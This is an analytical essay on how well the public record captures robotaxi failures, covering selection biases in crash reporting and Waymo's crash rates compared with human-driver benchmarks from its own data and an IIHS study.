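A crash report can reveal very little about the crash. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the narrative from every robotaxi crash report it filed. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) could give only basic facts, such as a Tesla backing into "a pole or tree at 1 mph", and an estimate of how often the cars crashed.

Tesla released all 17 crash narratives in May, and Electrek published summaries of them. In eight of the crashes, other road users ran into the Tesla. In five, the Tesla hit something stationary while its software was driving: a chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. The hitch, probably the strangest of these objects, stuck out into a residential street. Remote operators were driving in two more crashes, and the last two involved a dog and a punctured tyre. The narratives Tesla had kept secret therefore mostly described other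 people's errors and ordinary mistakes.

The coverage that followed is a small example of how publicity can skew a sample. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* opened with the two crashes under remote operators, which were 12% of the total. Leading with them was reasonable because they were newsworthy, but a reader who saw only the opening would get a poor idea of how Tesla's robotaxis usually crash.

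Tesla has been less open about its supervised software. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla redacted the reasons cars were stationary in live traffic lanes, with driver assistance on, in two fatal crashes. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the cars stopped because of something odd on the road or for no reason. In comments to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) objected to such redactions because the narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash happened.

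Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a human driver, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data. The Berkeley professor Steven Shladover told Understanding AI that censors also take down the public's posts about automated vehicles crashing or getting into difficulty. Only a few Chinese robotaxi crashes have had much coverage abroad. Several of these seem to have followed a breakdown in Wuhan in April, when Apollo Go cars stopped all over the city, some on freeways. Censors can't easily hide an event that large, so a foreign reader's sample of Chinese failures will be heavily skewed towards spectacular ones.

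### Dangerous acts without a crash

A robotaxi that runs a red light into an empty junction causes no damage to report. Such violations become known only if a witness or camera catches them and someone reports them.

In October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the supporting evidence was three links to video footage. If the allegation is true, this is an ordinary error in a fleet of about 1,000 cars. The allegation reached the agency because one person filmed the cars and another sent in a petition.

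People inside the companies see more than outsiders do. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited former Tesla workers who had labelled video from cars running Tesla's supervised driving software. They described cars that failed to avoid a construction zone, would not pull over for emergency vehicles and nearly struck children. These are all familiar situations. The workers can't show how common such failures were, though, because Tesla may have sent them videos of moments when the software had trouble.

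The Austin school district could count 19 illegal passes of its school buses by Waymo vehicles in one autumn because the buses carry cameras. Most crossings, stop signs and bus lanes have no similar monitoring. If cameras caught 90% of illegal passes but passers-by reported only 1% of failures to yield at crossings, 19 recorded cases of each would mean about 21 illegal passes and 1,900 failures to yield. School buses may therefore look like a special weakness of Waymo's software partly because violations there are more likely to be recorded.

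### What remote assistance and the ODD conceal

Some filters have the opposite effect and keep unusual failures out of the record. When a car stops at a scene it can't interpret and gets good advice, there is nothing to report. Companies also keep their cars away from some conditions, as Waymo did with roads that were likely to flood. The public record then contains no failures in those conditions, even if the software would have handled them badly.

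Koopman lists four things that must go right for remote help to work. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the situation, which may mean checking whether the car passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. The assistant also needs enough time and enough control over the car to solve the problem, and has to give the right answer. Koopman writes that, in a very real sense, every incident in the news is a failure of one of the four. That goes too far, because some incidents, such as another driver hitting a Waymo at a red light, involve none of them. But it explains why the public rarely hears about the requests that went well.

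Remote help can also hide a failure. In July 2025, one of Tesla's robotaxis stopped at the side of a street in Austin and did not continue. The safety monitor on board asked for support, and a remote operator drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. The crash report describes the operator's mistake but doesn't explain why the software had stopped. It may have stopped because of something unusual or for no reason.

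An invented example shows how these filters combine:

| Stage | Unusual failures | Ordinary failures | Unusual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving anywhere, with no remote help | 800 | 600 | 57% |
| Driving only within the ODD | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| With remote help | 200 | 450 | 31% |
| In the news | 40 | 9 | 82% |

The last row is again based on the assumption that journalists cover 20% of unusual failures and 2% of ordinary ones. Someone who relied on the news would conclude that unusual situations cause 82% of failures. The real figure is 31% for the fleet and 57% for the software on its own, with no limits on where it drives. The biases run in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

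Whether remote help distorts the record depends on the question. For a passenger or a pedestrian, a situation that an assistant resolved safely was not a failure, so 31% is the right answer. For a company that wants to employ fewer assistants or send its cars into snow, the problems missing from the record matter most.

### Does repair leave only one-off events?

In Robohub's *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018), Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, gave a different reason why many recorded failures might be unusual. He argued that one person's crash helps show how people crash, because other drivers will keep making the same mistake. But when a company discovers a mistake by its software, it finds the cause and updates every car, so that mistake "will generally never happen again". He noted that the few reported accidents that were a robotaxi's fault had all happened in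 unusual situations, such as merging with a bus in a lane wide enough for two vehicles.

Repairs can greatly change the mix of failures on record. Suppose a fault in ordinary left turns would cause about 100 failures over 100 million miles, but the company repairs it after the second. If 20 strange events also cause one failure each, they account for 20 of the 22 failures (91%) instead of 20 of 120 (17%). The record is accurate, because the repair prevented about 98 failures. It would mislead only someone who used it to predict how new software will fail before anyone has repaired it. Quick repair can also make an ordinary error look like a one-off event.

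Templeton allowed for exceptions. He thought one perception error usually reveals little about others, and that some conditions, such as fog, will stay difficult. He also warned that retraining a network after an accident might correct the problem very narrowly. He considered this a minor issue in 2018 because large teams such as Waymo used networks mainly for perception, not for driving decisions. Companies now use learned models for prediction and planning too, so his exception covers much more of the software.

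The record since then is mixed. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the company had announced remedies for both. Templeton also expected every company to learn something from the others' public accidents. But Zoox had to recall its software in 2025 because a car could move after a collision while a person was close by, less than two years after Cruise's recall for a similar fault. Uber's and Cruise's programmes shut down before anyone could find out whether a repair would have lasted, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) blames a single crash for each shutdown.

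Publicity also distorts this comparison. News outlets are more likely to report a defect that comes back after a recall than one that stays fixed, so the failures people hear about will make repair look less effective than it is.

### The most useful correction

In the invented example, publicity causes the largest distortion, but for crashes it is also the easiest to avoid. Starting from NHTSA's reports instead of the news removes most of it. Full narratives would then make it easier to work out what went wrong.

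Neither of these accounts for the dangerous acts that ended without a crash, which are probably the largest group missing from the sample. Waymo's school-bus violations and entries into closed lanes, for example, were frequent but led to no reported collisions. Recording such acts systematically would therefore do the most to correct the sample.

Independent reviewers could estimate the share of failures that happen in unspecified situations by checking a random sample of a fleet's driving. If a fleet commits one dangerous act every 10,000 miles (an invented rate), a million randomly chosen miles would contain about 100. Waymo's cars drove a million miles about every two days in late 2025, judging by Understanding AI's estimate of almost 15 million miles a month. If 10 of the 100 acts happened in unspecified situations, the true share would probably be between 5% and 18%. The sample has to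 be random, because software that picks out odd-looking clips would again over-represent unusual situations. Reviewers would also need records of the cars' requests for help, to see which situations the assistants had resolved.

A sample of this size would miss the rarest and most severe failures, so crash reports remain the better source for those. For other failures, the sample would probably lower the apparent share of unusual situations, since speeding past a school and driving between cones into a closed lane are mistakes in familiar scenes. But those mistakes came to light because witnesses knew the car was breaking a rule. If a car does something dangerous in a situation no rule covers, a bystander may see nothing wrong, so there could be more such cases than anyone has noticed.

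## Crash rates of robotaxi fleets and human drivers

Recalls, investigations and crash reports record failures. A crash rate also includes the miles driven without a crash, so it can measure how dangerous a fleet is even when nobody knows why its cars crashed. Researchers need the fleet's mileage to calculate the rate and a benchmark for human drivers to compare it with.

### Waymo's figures through June 2026

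Waymo publishes both for its own fleet. Its latest results, which Waymo (2026) announced on September 24, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
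|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflates in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflates in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These rates include crashes that other people caused. They correspond to about 183 injury crashes, compared with the benchmark's 1,024, and three serious ones, compared with 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo includes a serious injury only if it can get a police report that confirms it.

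To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers divide the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet's record counts its own cars, so it should be compared with the vehicle rate. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), another Waymo paper, lists several earlier studies that mixed crash counts with vehicle counts, which makes a fleet look worse than it is.

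Waymo then raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate by nearly half, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. In calculating the human rate, it also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. This treats Waymos and human-driven cars alike, but it omits some of the harm a robotaxi can cause by stopping where it shouldn't, such as the crash beside the Waymo stranded near the Golden Gate Bridge.

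### The IIHS study

Waymo chose all of these methods itself, so an outside check is valuable. IIHS, a research body funded by US insurers, released one in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same four urban areas, again excluding freeways. The study still relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions.

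People seldom call the police about a scraped bumper, but at the time robotaxi companies had to report one to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues therefore looked for the robotaxi crashes that would have reached the police if ordinary people had been driving. They started with 1,692 reports from all companies and merged the duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. They also dropped two that had no usable narrative, which left 736.

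For each of the 736 crashes, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on its side. The answer was always yes if an airbag had inflated, and probably no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, or 22% in total, and 64 of these 159 involved driverless Waymos. The reports recorded police involvement in 68% of the crashes marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no, which broadly supports the sorting.

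Waymo's rate came to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. For injury crashes it was 81% lower. The result for all crashes depends heavily on where the researchers drew the line:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with police-reported human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported crash | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
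| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of its crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes reported to police. Counting the uncertain cases, as Teoh and colleagues did, is the more cautious of the two reasonable choices.

### Why the cities differ

| Urban area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
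|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's figure is very unreliable, since one fewer crash would have made it 48% lower. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. In Phoenix, part of the gap may come from Arizona's reporting rules. Drivers there had to report crashes with damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, and this lower threshold probably raised the reported human crash rate.

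San Francisco has the smallest reliable reduction in the IIHS study, but in Waymo's own data it has the largest reduction in injury crashes of any city, at 90%. Much of this difference comes from the human benchmarks. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, over five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from giving more weight to the dense streets where Waymo drives. That weighting is sensible because those streets are more dangerous for everyone, but a company's choices like this one can greatly affect the percentage.

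Even on the harsher benchmark, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 55% below the IIHS average of 1.49 for human drivers. This benchmark is harsher because it counts every injury alleged in a Waymo crash, but only injuries recorded by police in human drivers' crashes. The choice of benchmark considerably changes the size of Waymo's advantage.

A benchmark of average drivers includes drunk, tired and distracted ones. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious people crash at two thirds of the average rate. If that holds for injuries, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 73% against such drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) instead used ride-hail drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark and found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often. But Scanlon and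 colleagues note that ride-hail companies had no common standard for which crashes to report, so their crash rates are hard to interpret.

### Where the reductions lie

A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), divided the crashes of its first 56.7 million driverless miles into 11 types. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's latest release uses the same types, and with nearly five times the mileage, intersections still stand out:

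| Type of injury crash | Benchmark predicts | Waymo had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% lower |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% lower |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% lower |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% lower |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% lower |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% lower |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% lower |
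| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% lower |

Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver hits the Waymo. In the IIHS study, driverless Waymos hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers hit them from behind 40% less often, though that difference could be due to chance.

The single-vehicle row matters most for unspecified situations because a car that misreads a flooded dip or a fallen ladder will often crash with no other vehicle involved. Waymo had two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271 million miles. Many of its cars had nobody on board to injure, but its single-vehicle crashes also caused no airbag deployments, compared with 54 predicted from the benchmark. The IIHS single-vehicle crash rate, which includes crashes without injuries, is 85% lower than that of human drivers, but it is based on only four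 crashes.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports this by comparing the mix of crash types, without using mileage data. It finds that single-vehicle crashes as a share of all crashes were 0.19 to 0.56 times as high for driverless cars as for human drivers. The paper covers every company, but Waymo accounts for at least 79% of those driverless crashes.

The percentages in this row are still a poor measure of how well the software handles surprises. People often have single-vehicle crashes because they are drunk, speeding or asleep, and a computer avoids crashes with those causes even if it handles a fallen ladder badly. The small number of robotaxi crashes is better evidence of how the software handles surprises than the percentage reduction relative to human drivers.

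### Tesla, Zoox and other fleets

According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo is the only company that volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for other companies. In the IIHS data, Zoox had 53 crashes on public roads by the end of 2024. Ten of these were serious enough that a person might have reported them, and Zoox's vehicle was probably the main contributor in one.

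Some commentators put Tesla's robotaxi crash rate at about three times that of human drivers. Such estimates need a reliable mileage figure and a consistent definition of a crash. Counting every reported crash, however minor, makes Waymo's crash rate look 83% higher than that of human drivers, so Tesla's threefold difference could shrink considerably if someone sorted its crashes as IIHS sorted Waymo's. Many of Tesla's cars carried safety monitors, though, who may have prevented crashes that would have happened with the software driving alone.

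### Zipper's doubts about the comparison

The best-known sceptical article is by David Zipper, who writes about transport for Bloomberg. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, collected researchers' doubts about Waymo's record. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied point by point. (Its author disclosed that his or her wife works for Google, which belongs to the same parent company as Waymo.)

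Zipper noted that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though the company was directly responsible for neither. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher, divided the miles by the deaths and got a worse rate than the US average of one death per 80 million miles. The Argument objected that this compares a count of cars in fatal crashes with a count of deaths. A two-car crash that kills one person adds only one death to the national figure, even though both cars were in a fatal crash.

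A fairer calculation uses the IIHS data, in which human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about once per 45 million miles. At that rate, human-driven vehicles would have about three involvements in 127 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had two, which is too close to three to show a difference. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will need about 2 billion miles, and Waymo agrees that it doesn't have enough miles yet.

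The Argument calls it a safe bet that deaths will follow the same pattern as injuries and airbag deployments. That is probably right, but Scanlon and colleagues warn that good performance in minor crashes may not predict performance in the worst ones, because a larger share of fatal crashes are pedestrian, single-vehicle or head-on crashes. Waymo's reductions are very large for pedestrian and single-vehicle crashes. It had nine head-on crashes that inflated an airbag, compared with the benchmark's 13, a difference that could easily be chance.

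Another doubt is that robotaxi crashes may injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty. Koopman points out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half their miles without a passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that, among fairly severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so the empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. But airbags inflate in empty Waymos too, and Waymo's airbags inflate 95% less often than those in human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore lower the injury figures somewhat but don't explain the low rate of severe crashes.

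Henry Liu, the University of Michigan engineer who co-wrote the paper on the curse of rarity, told Zipper that nobody outside Waymo has the raw data. The Argument answered that anyone can download the crash list and the mileage by location. These public data are enough to recalculate Waymo's crash rates, but they don't include the sensor records that would show why its cars crashed.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants to know how much remote assistants contribute to Waymo's low crash rate. Waymo pointed to an outside audit that found its remote assistance follows good industry practice. That finding doesn't show how often assistants prevent a crash, so the low rate can't be credited to the software alone.

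Zipper also argues that safer miles may not mean fewer crashes. He told Streetsblog NYC that people may take more car trips or give up public transport (*waymo is not in the vision zero toolbox data*, 2026). Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its benefit, but that is the wrong calculation. At an 82% lower rate, robotaxis would add injury crashes only if they drove more than about 5.5 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced. A robotaxi that replaces a private car should stay well below that, even counting its empty miles. One that replaces a trip on a bus that runs anyway replaces no driving, so each of its miles adds a little risk.

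### What a low rate implies about causes

Unspecified situations could cause any share of a fleet's failures even if its crash rate is low, but a low rate limits how often those situations can have led to injuries. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of its 64 driverless crashes (16%). If the same share applies to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, its cars were, or may have been, the main contributors in about 29.

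The number of injury crashes from unspecified situations then depends on their share of the 29:

| Share of the 29 in unspecified situations | Injury crashes | Miles per injury crash |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 90 million |
| 50% | 14 or 15 | 19 million |
| 100% | 29 | 9 million |

Even in the bottom row, unspecified situations would cause injury crashes at only about 3% of the rate at which human drivers have them from all causes. This limit is approximate because the 29 crashes are estimated from a small sample, 10 crashes out of 64, and could reasonably be anywhere from 16 to 48. The 29 also exclude crashes in which a Waymo played a lesser part. Counting all 183 crashes avoids relying on the coding and gives a limit of 18% of the human rate.

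Liability insurance claims provide a separate check because they concern damage for which someone holds the company responsible. Waymo reports that a study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent car models.

If Waymo eliminated every injury crash in which its car was the main contributor, its injury rate would fall by only 16%, from 0.67 to about 0.56 per million miles. On these figures, even if unspecified situations cause most failures, handling them perfectly would reduce the injury rate by at most that much, unless it also helped Waymo's cars avoid other people's mistakes.

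Liu told Zipper that in "like 95%" of accidents and disengagements, the situation is routine for a human driver. This was an offhand estimate without published data behind it. Even if it's accurate, it isn't strong evidence against the claim, because a situation can be routine for humans without being specified. People in yellow clothing, for example, are routine for human drivers but weren't for the perception system that Koopman's team tested.

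### When every car has the same fault

The limits above and Waymo's confidence intervals both assume that crashes are independent of each other. This is mostly true of human drivers, because one person's bad decision doesn't make thousands of others repeat it at the same moment. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions all over the city.

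Suppose a citywide emergency, such as an earthquake at rush hour, happens on average once per billion fleet miles and makes Waymo's cars cause 300 injury crashes in an hour. That averages 0.3 crashes per million miles, nearly half of Waymo's current rate, but there is a 76% chance that the first 271 million miles would not include such an event. If the same 300 crashes happened separately over the billion miles, about 81 would be expected in the first 271 million. A low crash rate is therefore much weaker evidence about rare situations that affect the whole fleet than about rare situations that affect one car.

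Software updates create a similar problem. Liu questions whether it makes sense to pool the records of old and new versions, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. Waymo (2026) said in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At their usual rate, they have about three injury crashes a week. If a bad update raised the rate to the human level for a week, they would have about 15, but Waymo's lifetime reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%.

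Weekly figures would show a change that large almost at once, though a doubling would take several weeks to distinguish from chance. Waymo pools its data because smaller samples make the estimates less certain. That is a good reason to publish the lifetime average, but it doesn't justify leaving out the weekly figures.

Waymo's last two data releases give a rough idea of how its recent software performs. If the method stayed the same between them, its cars had about 30 injury crashes from April to June 2026, compared with about 160 expected from the benchmark. So the low average crash rate doesn't come only from older versions. As Templeton described, one update to the shared software can also correct every car.

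### Freeways, new cities and snow

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so its 82% reduction doesn't measure how its cars handle the closed freeway lanes that led to two recalls. People also crash less per mile on freeways, so the human rate is harder to beat there. According to Scanlon and colleagues, human drivers have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on freeways in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. Waymo's rate on Phoenix streets is 0.56. If its rate were the same on the city's freeways, it would be only 20% below the human rate there.

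New cities are a more direct test of whether unfamiliar surroundings cause injuries. Waymo's injury crash rate varies fairly little, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, although the human benchmarks range from 1.95 to 6.71. Atlanta, the newest city in the data, has a rate of 0.81, which is above Waymo's average but based on only about seven crashes. Atlanta's unfamiliar roads evidently didn't cause a surge of injuries, though Waymo decides when a city is ready and which streets to serve first. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how often Waymo's cars would crash in snow.
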